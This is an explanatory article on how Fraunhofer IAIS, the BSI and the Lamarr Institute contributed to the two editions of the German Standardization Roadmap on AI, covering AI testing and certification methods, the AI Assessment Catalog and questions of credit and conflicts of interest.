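# Fraunhofer IAIS, the Lamarr Institute and the German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence

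## The Roadmap and the part played by the two institutes

DIN and DKE's *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) describes which technical standards exist for artificial intelligence and which are missing, and recommends work to fill the gaps. A second, much longer edition followed in 2022. Both editions have a chapter on testing and certifying AI systems, and Maximilian Poretschkin and Daniel Loevenich led the responsible working group both times. Poretschkin was from the Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems (Fraunhofer IAIS), an applied-research institute in Sankt Augustin, near Bonn, and Loevenich was from the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), Germany's cybersecurity authority.

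Fraunhofer IAIS is also one of four partners in the Lamarr Institute for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence, a research centre founded in 2022. The overlap makes it easy to credit one institute with the other's work.

### DIN, DKE and the route to Europe

DIN, the German Institute for Standardization, has been the national standards organisation since 1975, under a contract with the federal government. DKE, a joint body of DIN and the electrical engineers' association VDE, covers electrical engineering, electronics and information technology. Neither is a government agency. Their standards come from committees open to anyone with an interest in the subject, including manufacturers, consumer groups, universities, testing companies and public authorities.

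DIN represents Germany in the European committee CEN and the worldwide organisation ISO, and DKE does so in their electrotechnical counterparts, CENELEC and IEC. In the first edition of the Roadmap, DIN and DKE state that almost 90 percent of their work is European or international.

A "mirror committee" at DIN follows the work of the European and international committees and agrees on a German position on AI. German experts then have to win agreement for it in those committees, where other countries bring positions of their own. In 2020 the main international venue was ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. Europe had only a temporary focus group, which CEN and CENELEC had founded in 2019 to draft their own roadmap; JTC 21, the committee that now writes the European AI standards, came later.

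### Standards, certificates and the law

A standard is a document of technical rules that a recognised standards body adopts by consensus of the interested parties. A standard for electric kettles, for example, might set how hot the handle may get and how a laboratory should measure this. Standards are voluntary unless a contract, a law or a regulation refers to them.

A DIN SPEC is a German specification that a group can produce faster than a standard, because it needs neither full consensus nor the participation of every interested party. As a result, fewer people have agreed to it. For example, a few firms could write one on how kettles exchange data with a phone app when hardly anyone sells such kettles yet.

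Conformity assessment means showing that a product, process, organisation or person meets specified requirements. A kettle's maker, for example, can do this alone by testing the handle in its own laboratory and signing a declaration. Certification is a narrower form of conformity assessment, in which a third party independent of both supplier and user confirms that the requirements are met.

Harmonised standards supply technical details that EU law leaves open. The law requires electrical appliances to be safe, for example, but does not set a maximum temperature for kettle handles. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to supply such details. Once the Commission has published the reference of the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a kettle that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. This is called the presumption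 of conformity. A manufacturer may still sell a kettle with another design, but then has to show by other means that it is safe enough.

The EU's AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021, uses the same construction for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. DIN and DKE go through the procedure in the second edition:

1. The Commission drafts a request for standards and consults the standards bodies and other interested parties.
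2. The member states vote on the request in a committee.
3. The European standards bodies accept the request and write the standard, while a consultant whom the Commission pays checks whether the text meets the request and the law.
4. The Commission decides whether to list the standard in the Official Journal. A member state or the European Parliament can still object to a standard after its listing.

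The EU's regulation on standardization uses "harmonised" for any standard that the European bodies adopt at the Commission's request for use with EU legislation. DIN and DKE use the word only for standards that have been listed in the Official Journal. The narrower usage is more helpful because only the listing brings the presumption of conformity. A European standard can be published and on sale without having this legal effect.

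A roadmap comes before all of these steps. It can list existing standards, identify gaps, and recommend new standards to fill them. It cannot oblige a committee to open a project, a ministry to fund one, or a company to comply with anything. DIN and DKE planned to pass the results of the first edition to the relevant standards committees next, and they appealed to the federal ministries for support.

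Before a recommendation in the Roadmap can become a rule with legal effect, a committee must take up the subject, many countries must negotiate a standard, and the Commission must decide to list the result. The idea can change or be dropped at each step. It could also have come from experts in other countries, who were thinking about how to test AI too. A resemblance between a passage in the Roadmap and a later European standard is therefore rather weak evidence that the passage led to the standard. Better evidence would be a project that demonstrably started because of the Roadmap, or a person who carried a draft from one committee to the next.

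### How the two editions came about

In its AI strategy of November 2018, the federal government undertook to develop a roadmap jointly with DIN. This commitment came under "setting standards", the tenth of the strategy's twelve fields of action. DIN and DKE began work on the first edition on 16 October 2019 on behalf of the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Energy. About 300 experts took part; the foreword gives a more exact count of 185 authors and 88 other participants.

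They worked in seven groups: basic topics; ethics; quality, conformity assessment and certification; IT security; industrial automation; mobility and logistics; and medicine. The computer scientist Wolfgang Wahlster chaired a steering group of twenty people from industry, politics, science and civil society. The steering group met six times in 2020, then settled the final recommendations by consensus in a closed meeting with the heads of the working groups. The government received the roadmap at its Digital Summit on 30 November 2020, according to DIN's *First edition of the German Standardization Roadmap Artificial Intelligence*. The roadmap contained more than 70 standardization needs and five overarching recommendations, one of them for a national programme called "Trusted AI" to develop tests for AI systems.

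The same ministry, by then responsible for economic affairs and climate action, commissioned the second edition. Work started on 20 January 2022 with an online event for more than 600 people. Over 570 experts contributed, this time in nine groups and entirely online. The new subjects were sociotechnical systems (roughly, how AI fits into workplaces and organisations), financial services, and energy and the environment. Ethics moved from its own group into the basic topics. The certification working group became "Testing and certification".

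A Coordination Group of 17 members replaced the steering group. It had existed since May 2021 with a mandate from three federal ministries, and an Expert Group of 24 supported it. The second edition lists more than 116 standardization needs and six central recommendations, the first of which is a certification programme for trustworthy AI.

The Commission's proposal for the AI Act, which came between the two editions, was more important than the growth in numbers. In 2020 there was no draft European law for the Roadmap to support, and its stated aim was to strengthen German industry and science in international competition. In 2022 DIN and DKE kept that aim and added the task of identifying the standards the Act would need.

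### Who took part

Both editions list their authors and further working-group members with their affiliations. The table shows everyone listed from Fraunhofer IAIS and the University of Bonn, plus Loevenich and Dirk Hecker, who represented a wider Fraunhofer alliance.

| Person | Affiliation in the Roadmap | First edition, 2020 | Second edition, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximilian Poretschkin | Fraunhofer IAIS | Co-head of the certification working group, author | Co-head of the certification working group, member of the Expert Group, author |
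| Daniel Loevenich | BSI | Co-head of the certification working group, author | Co-head of the certification working group, member of the Expert Group, author |
| Dirk Hecker | Fraunhofer alliance for big data and AI | Member of the steering group, author | None |
| Stefan Wrobel | Fraunhofer IAIS | None | Member of the Coordination Group, author |
| Michael Mock | Fraunhofer IAIS | Author | None |
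| Rebekka Görge | Fraunhofer IAIS | None | Further working-group member |
| Armin Cremers | University of Bonn | Author | Author |
| Sergio Genovesi | University of Bonn | None | Author |
| Julia Maria Mönig | University of Bonn | None | Further working-group member |

TU Dortmund University, another Lamarr partner, does not appear in either edition's lists. Sebastian Zaunseder is listed as an author in the second edition, but he belonged to the Dortmund University of Applied Sciences and Arts, a different institution. The fourth partner, the Fraunhofer Institute for Material Flow and Logistics (IML), is absent too.

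These roles differ considerably in importance. The heads of the working groups led the work on content and reported upwards, so Poretschkin and Loevenich were directly involved in the certification chapter of both editions. Hecker and Wrobel sat on bodies responsible for the direction of the whole Roadmap, alongside representatives of companies, ministries and associations. This gave the Fraunhofer side a voice at that level, but it is not evidence that either of them shaped a particular passage on testing. Even less can be said about the others, because the lists do not assign people to working groups. Mock or Cremers may have written part of the certification chapter or worked on something else.

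The two co-heads should not get credit for everything in their chapter. The group had many members, and the overarching recommendations needed the agreement of the steering group and the heads of the other groups. Fraunhofer IAIS co-led the work, but it would be a considerable overstatement to say that it wrote the German position on AI certification.

Fraunhofer IAIS also has an interest in the subject, since it offers AI assessment services and stands to gain if customers and laws come to demand tests. Its *Offerings for AI assurance & AI assessments*, which lists Poretschkin as head of the department for AI assurance and assessments, describes work for companies, such as a tool made for an international technology corporation to find and reduce distortions in training data. This interest is not improper, because standardization is supposed to be the work of interested parties, and the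 association of the TÜV testing companies had a seat on both supervisory bodies. But it is a reason to judge the group's proposals on their arguments and not on the standing of the people who made them.

### What belongs to the Lamarr Institute

The Lamarr Institute grew out of the Competence Center Machine Learning Rhine-Ruhr (ML2R), whose launch Fraunhofer IAIS's *Spreading Machine Learning* (2018) announced in October 2018. The federal research ministry initiated and funded the centre. Its members were the four institutions that make up the Lamarr Institute today: TU Dortmund University, the University of Bonn, Fraunhofer IAIS and Fraunhofer IML. According to the Lamarr Institute, ML2R took its new name on 1 July 2022 and moved to long-term funding from the federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia. Two months earlier, *Kurzbeschreibung Lamarr-Institut* (2022), from the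 state's ministry of culture and science (Ministerium für Kultur und Wissenschaft des Landes Nordrhein-Westfalen), still called it the "future" institute.

The Lamarr Institute could not have contributed to the first edition, which came out nineteen months before the institute existed. Its predecessor, ML2R, existed in 2020, but no one listed in the first edition gives it as an affiliation, so there is no good case for crediting the institute through ML2R.

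The second edition is harder to judge. Work on it ran from January to December 2022, and the Lamarr Institute existed for roughly the second half of that time. The institute also shares people with Fraunhofer IAIS. TU Dortmund University's *Lamarr Institute for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence Inaugurated* lists Wrobel, who holds posts at both the University of Bonn and Fraunhofer, among those who opened the institute. The Lamarr Institute's profile *Rebekka Görge* places her in the AI assurance and certification team at "the Lamarr site" of Fraunhofer IAIS. Poretschkin has written for the institute's blog.

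Yet no one in the second edition is listed under the Lamarr name, so the Roadmap offers no evidence that anyone contributed on the institute's behalf. People connected with the institute may still have contributed, since it is a joint undertaking of its partners, whose staff may well go on using their home institution's name. Outdated lists are a less convincing explanation. The institute was only a few months old, but the editors recorded at least one later move, Johannes Winter's to another AI centre in September 2022, and marked his old post as former.

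The institute's own web pages support the same conclusion. The Lamarr Institute's *Dr. Maximilian Poretschkin* mentions that he heads the Roadmap's group on testing and certification, but introduces him as the leader of a team at Fraunhofer IAIS. The introduction to his blog post, *How can the trustworthiness and transparency of AI systems be guaranteed?*, gives the same affiliation. Its picture credit names ML2R, which suggests that the post predates the Lamarr Institute. These pages are evidence that the institute, and probably ML2R before it, helped to publicize his work on certification, but credit for the work on the Roadmap belongs to Fraunhofer IAIS, a partner in the Lamarr Institute since July 2022.

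## The first edition, 2020: how an AI system could be tested and certified

Fraunhofer IAIS and the BSI were already working together on tests for AI before work on the Roadmap began. In late 2018 the state of North Rhine-Westphalia set up KI.NRW, a platform for applied AI whose office Fraunhofer IAIS runs. In May 2019 the two institutions announced that, under this platform, they would develop a catalogue that testing organisations could use to assess AI applications. According to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Kompetenzplattform KI.NRW entwickelt mit Beteiligung des BSI einen Prüfkatalog zur Zertifizierung* (2019), they planned to publish it in early 2020. It did not come out until 2021, after the first edition of the Roadmap.

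### The 2019 white paper

Fraunhofer IAIS's *Building trust in artificial intelligence* (July 2019) announced the project's first publication, a white paper. Its thirteen authors came from computer science, philosophy and law, and the state government sponsored the work.

In *Trustworthy Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Cremers, Englander and colleagues name six areas an auditor should examine: autonomy and control, fairness, transparency, reliability, security, and data protection. Autonomy and control concerns whether users can still make their own decisions and intervene. Reliability covers the correctness of the outputs, estimates of their uncertainty, and robustness against harmful or unexpected inputs. Security covers attacks on the application and dangers arising from it.

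An expert group of the European Commission had published similar principles in April 2019, but Cremers and colleagues found them too general for certification. For fairness, they proposed first naming the groups that an application must not disadvantage, then choosing a measurable definition, such as an equal hit rate for every group. It is much easier for an auditor to check whether a system recognises children as often as adults than to check whether it is "fair".

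The white paper clearly influenced the Roadmap. DIN and DKE cite it for their categories of quality criteria, and some passages of the first edition match it almost word for word, including one on the conflict between accuracy and explainability. Poretschkin was one of the white paper's three project leaders, and Armin Cremers, Dirk Hecker and Michael Mock were authors of both documents. The certification working group also acknowledged ideas from Plattform Lernende Systeme, a network of AI experts that the federal research ministry had started. According to acatech's *Certification of AI* (2020), the network published its own white paper in the same month as the Roadmap.

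### A pedestrian detector

DIN and DKE illustrate the certification chapter with an economics ministry project on AI-based driving functions. The project used pedestrian detection as its test case and aimed to produce a chain of argument that would convince experts that such a function is safe. The chapter has no figures for the detector, so all the numbers below are invented.

Suppose a carmaker trains a detector on camera images in which people have marked the pedestrians, then tests it on new images showing 10,000 pedestrians. The detector finds 9,900 of them, so its recall, the share of real pedestrians it finds, is 99 percent. It also raises 1,100 false alarms, for example at signposts. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is therefore 9,900 out of 11,000, or 90 percent.

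The working group separated the technical test of measuring these figures from the judgement of whether 99 percent is enough for a car in a city. It expected standards to deal mainly with the technical tests and left much of the rest to regulation and public debate. This seems right, since a laboratory can measure how many pedestrians a detector misses but has no authority to decide how many misses are acceptable. A purely technical certificate would therefore not show that the car is safe enough.

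### Why ordinary software tests fall short

A programmer who writes a rule by hand, such as "brake if an obstacle is closer than ten metres", can test the code against the rule and sometimes prove it correct. Nobody can write a complete rule for what a pedestrian looks like in every posture, coat and light. A pedestrian detector's behaviour comes from its training data and up to millions of numerical parameters. Cremers and colleagues point out that testers cannot break such a model down into units and check them one by one. They have to test the whole model on data separate from the training data.

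The working group accepted that such a system will never be right every time. It proposed defining a sufficient level of accuracy, showing that the system reaches it, and guarding against the errors it still makes by other means. The carmaker could require the system to reach a recall of 98.5 percent and add a radar that brakes for any large obstacle. It would still have to justify the remaining risk for this particular use.

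The result also depends on the test images. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 pedestrians were out at night, and that the detector missed 60 of these. Its recall at night is 88 percent, although its overall recall is still 99 percent. The group therefore wanted testers to examine the data too. Training data should match the conditions of use, and any artificial images that developers add when real ones are scarce should meet the same quality requirements.

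Even a sound test result can go out of date. In concept drift, the world changes: e-scooters become common, for example, when the training images contain hardly any. In model drift, the detector itself changes because it goes on learning in use. The group proposed several remedies:

- Developers can change the model only in structured updates that preserve the tested properties. This helps against model drift, but a detector that stays the same will still encounter the new e-scooters.
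- Operators can monitor performance indicators continuously, as in the certification of cloud services, or add safeguards that keep the system out of critical states. The group conceded that the choice of suitable indicators was still a matter of research.
- A human can supervise the system. This is a weak remedy for a pedestrian detector, because a driver may have less than a second to notice an error.

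Uncertainty is harder to deal with. A detector typically attaches a confidence value to each alarm. If the values were accurate, about 900 of every 1,000 alarms with a confidence of 90 percent would be correct. In a complex model, only 700 might be, and this can't be seen from the value alone. The cause may be poor data, a model too simple for the task, or real randomness in what the model has to predict. The group described a layered design in which the driver takes over when the detector reports too much uncertainty, but this works only if the reports are accurate. Researchers had methods for correcting confidence values, but the group saw an urgent need for efficient, generally applicable ones.

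Developers often cannot tell why a detector raised an alarm. The detector might rely on the pavement beneath people's feet, for example, and then miss someone in the road. Cremers and colleagues mention an image-recognition system that identified horses by a watermark on the photographs. The working group asked developers to document their data, their choice of method, and how far the people who labelled the images agreed. It also discussed methods such as LIME, which uses a model's inputs and outputs to estimate which parts of an input mattered, but it considered methods for images to be at an early stage. Opaque models are often more accurate, so if the carmaker switches to a more intelligible model, it may understand the errors better but have more of them.

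Finally, people can deceive a detector on purpose. Changes to an image that no human would notice can produce a wrong result, and inconspicuous stickers on traffic signs have caused a recognition system to make serious errors. Testers can adapt fuzzing, a method from ordinary software security that feeds a program large numbers of altered inputs, and can add attacks designed for machine learning. They still need to know when they have tested enough. DIN and DKE cite a review that found little correlation between the published measures of test coverage and robustness against attacks, and the chapter offers no remedy.

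### From test to certificate

For the procedure itself, the working group relied on the existing ISO/IEC 17000 series of standards, which applies to kettles as much as to software. It has five phases:

1. Selection: the assessor chooses the requirements and methods, such as a recall of at least 98.5 percent on a certain set of images.
2. Determination: the assessor gathers evidence by running the detector, inspecting documents and interviewing developers.
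3. Review: the assessor considers whether the evidence is suitable and sufficient. Five hundred pedestrians at night may be too few.
4. Decision: the assessor decides whether the evidence shows that the detector meets the requirements.
5. Attestation: the assessor issues a formal statement, such as a test report or a certificate.

Most of the difficulties specific to AI come up in the first two phases, which involve choosing requirements and finding methods to test them. In 2020 there were few standards to help. According to DIN and DKE, almost all published specifications on AI quality dealt with a particular application, such as emotion recognition or telecommunications networks. The exception was DIN SPEC 92001, a general quality model for AI. IEC 61508, a widely used standard for safety-related electronic systems, neither recommended nor excluded the use of AI.

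### Process tests and product tests

The working group distinguished two kinds of test. A process test checks how an organisation develops and operates an AI system. For the detector, the assessor would look at whether the developers recorded why they chose their accuracy measures, how they divided the images into training and test data, and whether they stored each version of the software with its training data. The organisation should also have people responsible for the effects on third parties, such as pedestrians.

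These processes continue after the sale. The carmaker should collect data from the road, pass what it learns back to the responsible stage of development, and be able to warn customers and authorities or recall affected cars. The group noted that some commercial aircraft transmit about one gigabyte of data per flight hour for this kind of monitoring. An AI system might need to transmit far more, so the group left developers to find a workable solution for each application.

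A product test checks the properties of the detector itself. It requires a uniform way to specify what the detector should do, metrics to measure how well it does so, a rule for when the result is good enough, and suitable tools. The depth of the test should depend on the risk. It can range from reading documents, to black-box tests, which use only inputs and outputs, to white-box tests, which also examine the inside of the system.

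Each kind of test makes up for a weakness in the other. A company with exemplary records can still build a detector that misses people at night, and a product test could reveal this. But the product test applies only to the version the laboratory examined. If the carmaker sends out an update a month later, a process test offers some assurance that the developers repeated their checks first. In *Vertrauenswürdige KI durch Standards?*, Beining (2020) similarly criticized EU rules for generally providing for a single assessment before a product goes on sale. Beining argued that a certificate for software that changes through updates is a snapshot that can quickly lose its value.

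To support process tests, the working group recommended a standard for AI management systems. A management system is the set of rules, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to pursue an aim such as quality. Companies can already be certified under ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security, but the group found that these standards cover only parts of what AI requires. DIN and DKE mention elsewhere in the first edition that the international committee SC 42 had already started a project on such a standard, so the eventual standard would be poor evidence of the Roadmap's influence.

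The group also called for "testability-by-design", meaning developers should prepare for tests when they design a system. The carmaker could build in an interface for test tools and have the detector log its intermediate results, so an assessor can later reconstruct why the car failed to brake. Cremers and colleagues had made the same demand in 2019. The working group called testability-by-design a medium-term research topic and mostly listed questions, such as how to adapt the usual analysis of possible failures to AI and how to keep that analysis up to date after development.

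### What the group could not solve

Product tests need metrics, and the right metric can depend heavily on the use. Cremers and colleagues note that the same pedestrian recognition could be part of a car, a drone or a surveillance system for a property. Suppose developers make the detector more sensitive, so that it finds 9,950 of the 10,000 pedestrians but also raises 9,950 false alarms. A security guard who checks each alarm on a screen might be happy with this, but a car would brake for a false alarm as often as for a person. Some models have no quality criterion of their own. For example, developers can compare word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, only within an application. The group wanted a solution to this problem but had none.

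Another unsolved problem was verifying neural networks, which means proving a property mathematically instead of trying out examples. The carmaker might want to know whether the detector still finds a certain pedestrian if the brightness of every pixel changes by up to two levels. Each pixel then has five possible values, so even a small image of 100 by 100 pixels has 5^10,000 variants. That number has almost 7,000 digits, far too many variants to test. Researchers can translate the network and the question into logical formulas or an optimisation problem and let a program search for a proof, but DIN and DKE describe the computing effort as extremely high for networks like those in self-driving cars. Even a successful proof would apply only to this image and this kind of change. It would not show that the detector recognises pedestrians in general, because nobody has a formal definition of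 what they look like.

### The "Trusted AI" programme

The working group ended its chapter with seven needs:

1. A national programme to develop standards for technical tests.
2. Certification of technical requirements first, with separate catalogues for legal and ethical ones.
3. Use of existing test methods and laboratories.
4. Broad participation in developing the tests, with pilot projects in industry.
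5. A management system standard that connects the various tests over the whole life of an AI system.
6. Uniform standards for AI assistants in public offices, such as chatbots for town halls.
7. More research, for example on verifying neural networks.

The sixth has little to do with certification, but the others form one plan. The steering group and the heads of the working groups made the programme one of the Roadmap's five overarching recommendations, under the name "Trusted AI". They asked for it to start as soon as possible and "with the highest priority".

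They argued that companies, public authorities and civil society were demanding reliable quality criteria and tests for AI, and that the lack of them was endangering its growth. Without good tests, nobody could show that a system was trustworthy, and people might reject useful applications. The programme was to define requirements for properties such as reliability, robustness, performance and functional safety. Participants would try out test principles on real applications, carry out pilot tests, derive standards from the results and bring these into international standardization. The tests would cover the AI systems and the management systems of the organisations providing them.

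The certification chapter also recommends that researchers develop AI systems that are trustworthy by design. Test criteria should use uniform terms and leave room for expansion, and ready-made test profiles for common uses should reduce the effort of testing. Germany should build a federal infrastructure for tests and certification on existing laboratories and establish the test standard at European level. DIN and DKE saw a chance to create the world's first certification programme of this kind. The recommendation had no budget or timetable, so it was more a request to the government than a workable plan.

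### The overlap of interest

The working group recommended basing the national programme partly on "Certified AI", a joint programme of Fraunhofer IAIS and the BSI. It also recommended drawing on existing international standards, the BSI's experience of applying them in IT security, and research at the German Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). Poretschkin and Loevenich, who led the group, worked for the organisations that ran "Certified AI".

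That project was already in preparation when the Roadmap came out. On 24 November 2020, six days before the government received the Roadmap, the heads of Fraunhofer IAIS and the BSI signed an agreement to develop product and process tests as a basis for standards. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Künstliche Intelligenz sicher und vertrauenswürdig gestalten* (2020) announced a large first project for early 2021, with funding from North Rhine-Westphalia and DIN among the partners. The Roadmap is therefore unlikely to have given rise to this work, and the influence seems to have run mainly from the work to the Roadmap.

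The roadmap had safeguards against undue influence. DIN and DKE disclosed the connection in the chapter. The roughly 300 participants included people from Stiftung Warentest, a consumer-testing foundation, and from a consumer advice centre. Working-group heads from Microsoft and IBM also had to be part of the consensus on the recommendations. Their companies might have to pay for the tests, so they had a reason to object to excessive ones.

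The safeguards were weaker than they sound. Poretschkin and Loevenich headed a working group, so they were among those who had to agree. Wolfgang Wahlster of DFKI chaired the steering group, which included Hecker, who was deputy director of Fraunhofer IAIS in 2019. Gerhard Schabhüser of the BSI took part as a member or permanent guest. All three institutions whose work was to support the programme were therefore represented in the body that adopted it.

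Open participation also has limits. Beining argued that influencing standards takes technical expertise, money and timely information, so mainly those with strong economic interests take part. Beining had some connection to the Roadmap, since Stefan Heumann, who helped plan the paper, represented their think tank, Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, on the steering group. The argument is about standardization in general, but it also applies to the Roadmap.

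The overlap barely weakens the case for better tests. The technical problems are real, and Beining also described AI as probabilistic, context-dependent and difficult to certify. The case for building on this particular project is weaker. Fraunhofer IAIS and the BSI had relevant experience, but the working group did not compare their project with any alternative, and a consensus that included the project's sponsors is a poor substitute for a comparison.

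## The second edition, 2021 to 2022: from general principles to a certification programme

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act gave tests for AI systems a legal purpose. Under the draft, the provider of a high-risk system, such as software that sorts job applications, would have to show that it met the law's requirements before putting it on the European market. In the second edition of the Roadmap, DIN and DKE list these requirements: risk management, suitable data, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider would also need a quality management system and would have to keep monitoring the system after the sale.

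The draft did not specify how accurate the software had to be or how to measure this, and few standards yet covered either question. Fraunhofer IAIS and its partners were already working on this problem.

### The "Certified AI" project

"Certified AI" (*Zertifizierte KI*) started in March 2021, a month before the Commission's proposal. According to DIN's *Certified AI*, Fraunhofer IAIS coordinates the project, and the other partners are the universities of Bonn and Cologne, RWTH Aachen University and DIN itself. Associated partners include the BSI and about 25 organisations from fields such as telecommunications, finance, chemicals and trade. The economics ministry of North Rhine-Westphalia funds the project, but DIN gives no amount. The partners first planned to finish in February 2026 and later extended the project to December.

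The programme aims to develop test criteria, methods and tools that make assessments of different AI systems comparable. DIN helps run "user circles", in which companies discuss the results and check them against real uses, and passes suitable results to standards committees. The Cologne partner is a chair of criminal law and legal philosophy, and one of the Bonn partners is a philosophy chair, so the work also covers legal and ethical questions.

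### The AI Assessment Catalog

The project's first major result was the catalogue that Fraunhofer IAIS and the BSI had announced in 2019. It came out in German in July 2021 and in English in January 2023. All ten authors were from Fraunhofer IAIS or the University of Bonn, none from the BSI.

Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, take over the six areas of the 2019 white paper, which they now call dimensions, and divide them into 19 risk areas:

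| Dimension | Subject | Risk areas |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Unjustified disadvantages for individuals | Unfair behaviour learned during development; later changes |
| Autonomy and control | Division of work between people and AI | Distribution of tasks; information and means to act for users and affected people |
| Transparency | Whether people can understand and reproduce results | Users and affected people; experts; auditability; later changes |
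| Reliability | Quality of the AI component's outputs | Standard cases; robustness; unsuitable inputs; uncertainty; later changes |
| Safety and security | Accidents and attacks | Functional safety; integrity and availability; later changes |
| Data protection | Personal data and trade secrets | Personal data; business information; later changes |

An assessor first has to decide what to assess. In a self-driving car, the core is the trained model that recognises pedestrians. The "AI component" consists of this model and the steps that prepare the images and process the model's outputs. The "embedding" is the ordinary software around this component, which might check whether successive outputs are consistent. The AI application includes the component and its embedding, but not the software that plans the car's route.

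The assessment then goes from possible damage to evidence:

1. For each dimension, the assessor or developer considers how much protection the application needs. This depends on what a failure could do to users, other people, the surroundings and the organisation responsible.
2. For each risk area, they describe the risks and set objectives.
3. They choose criteria that show whether the application meets the objectives, with numbers where possible.
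4. They document measures in four groups: data, AI component, embedding and operation.
5. They judge each risk area, then each dimension, and finally the application as a whole.

Poretschkin and colleagues borrow an example from the first edition of the Roadmap to show how criteria can depend on the possible damage. The BLEU score compares a machine translation with a human one on a scale from 0 to 100. The recommended minimum was 35 for social media posts and 45 for medical letters, where a mistake can do more harm.

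The dimensions can also conflict. A more accurate model can be harder to understand, and publishing all of a model's settings makes it more transparent but may help attackers. The developers therefore have to argue at the end that the application meets its objectives despite such trade-offs, and an expert judges whether the argument is plausible, complete and appropriate. The right balance for a medical system, whose results doctors need to understand, may be wrong for a camera that checks car bodies for scratches.

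### One dimension in practice: reliability

The pedestrian detector shows how the method works. A failure could kill someone, so the need for protection is plainly high. The catalogue's five risk areas for reliability lead to different questions (the numbers are again invented):

- **Standard cases:** Does the detector find people in ordinary images? The developers might require a recall of at least 98.5 percent.
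- **Robustness:** Does it still work when the image is noisy or someone has manipulated it? They might allow recall to fall to 97 percent under a specified amount of noise.
- **Unsuitable inputs:** Does the system notice images that it was never meant to process, for example because snow covers the lens? It should reject these and not guess.
- **Uncertainty:** Are about 90 percent of the alarms with a confidence of 90 percent correct?
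- **Later changes:** Does performance decline as streets change or the model goes on learning?

The developers then record what they have done about each risk. Under data, they could document how many night-time images they collected and show that the test images were not used in training. Under the AI component, they could explain their choice of model, and under embedding, they could describe the software that rejects snowy images. Under operation, they could explain how they will check for signs of decline.

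Suppose the detector reaches a recall of 99 percent, but its confidence values are too high. It would pass the test for standard cases but fail the one for uncertainty. Despite the high recall, the developers would have to correct the confidence values or redesign any handover to the driver that depends on them.

This is a considerable improvement on asking whether a detector is "reliable", because an outsider can dispute each step. But someone still has to choose the 98.5 percent threshold. Poretschkin and colleagues list established measures but leave the choice of measure and threshold to the individual case. Two carmakers could therefore follow the catalogue but use different thresholds, and their results would not be directly comparable. A certificate needs a common threshold, or at least a common rule for choosing one.

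The catalogue also assumes, unless stated otherwise, that an application has only one AI component. Assessors can use it to examine several components separately, but it does not cover how they interact.

### Evidence from use

In November 2020 Fraunhofer IAIS quoted its director, Stefan Wrobel, as promising first tests with companies the following year. Andreas Pinkwart, the state's economics minister until 2022, writes in a foreword to the catalogue that the institute's scientists have already used it successfully in pilot assessments. He names no companies and does not say what the assessors found. A public report of the results is hard to find, so this success is difficult to judge. It would be especially useful to know how much work an assessment takes and whether two teams would reach the same verdict on the same system.

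*Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) calls the catalogue the most comprehensive guideline for trustworthy AI known to its authors, but also says that the catalogue's size can make it cumbersome. For example, a developer who wants to check all the measures concerning data has to look through all six dimensions. Fraunhofer IAIS (2025) describes the catalogue as a kind of gold standard in Germany that many companies already use. That may be true, but Fraunhofer IAIS wrote the catalogue and sells assessments.

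The draft AI Act required providers to prepare technical documentation and set out its contents in an annex. Poretschkin and colleagues state that the catalogue's method covers four points of that annex and part of a fifth. A provider could therefore use the method to prepare for an assessment under the Act, but would not automatically meet the law's requirements.

### How the second edition uses the catalogue

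DIN and DKE cite the catalogue for several definitions, including reliability and autonomy, and summarise its method in the chapter on testing and certification. They also adapt its diagram of an AI application. This is better evidence of influence than a resemblance between the two texts would be.

The list of test dimensions is similar, but data quality becomes a dimension of its own, perhaps partly because the draft Act had a separate article on data. Data protection joins safety and security under one heading.

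The general framework has three levels. DIN and DKE illustrate them with a system that looks for diseases in X-ray images:

- **Technical requirements:** How often does the system assign an image to the right disease?
- **Application-specific requirements:** Is this accurate enough to support a radiologist's decision?
- **Ethical and normative requirements:** Should such a system assist specialists or replace them?

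Standards for technical tests would be "horizontal", applying across different uses, while "vertical" standards would cover the needs of a particular field, such as medicine. The certification programme would check technical specifications and applicable legal requirements but leave out ethical questions. In 2020 the working group had wanted to begin with technical requirements and add separate catalogues for legal and ethical ones, so the new plan covered more of the law but less of ethics.

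### Systems made of many parts

The second edition departs most from both the first edition and the catalogue in how it treats systems with several components and suppliers. DIN and DKE describe a system for detecting credit card fraud. A card operator supplies transaction data, an AI company's learning system derives rules from it, and a bank uses these rules to stop suspicious payments. The bank is responsible to its customers for the whole process but controls only part of it. DIN and DKE doubt that contracts can usually specify the quality of every part in enough detail. They want assessors to test each part and combine the results.

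For this, they propose starting with the risks of the whole system and working down to its components. For the car, the risk is that it hits a pedestrian at night. Engineers would turn this into a requirement for the braking system and then for the detector, such as a recall of at least 95 percent at night. If the detector reaches only 88 percent, the assessor works back up from the detector to the whole car and asks whether another part makes up for the weakness.

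DIN and DKE also distinguish effectiveness from correctness, as evaluators of IT security do. Suppose the carmaker adds a radar that brakes for large obstacles. The radar is effective if it prevents collisions with the people the detector misses. It is correct if the developers built it, and the operators run it, according to the specification. A radar that meets its specification may still do little to protect small children. Assessors would examine correctness in stages of increasing depth, each building on the one before.

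The BSI's influence seems strongest here. The BSI is the source of the diagrams showing the three levels and the path from risks to tests, and the method closely resembles established IT security evaluations. The chapter thus combines a catalogue from Fraunhofer IAIS with an approach familiar from the BSI's field. This is a plausible result of joint leadership, although it is unclear from the diagrams who wrote the surrounding text.

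### Nine needs for standards and research

The working group ended the chapter with nine needs, two of which concern methods for explaining an AI system's decisions. Developers often judge an explanation by whether it looks sensible to them, but a sensible explanation can be false. The group wanted precise requirements for what such methods should show, along with reference data for which the right explanation is known in advance. For example, researchers could create images in which only an object's shape determines the correct answer. If a method then attributes the model's correct answers to the background, the method or the model is faulty, and further tests can show which.

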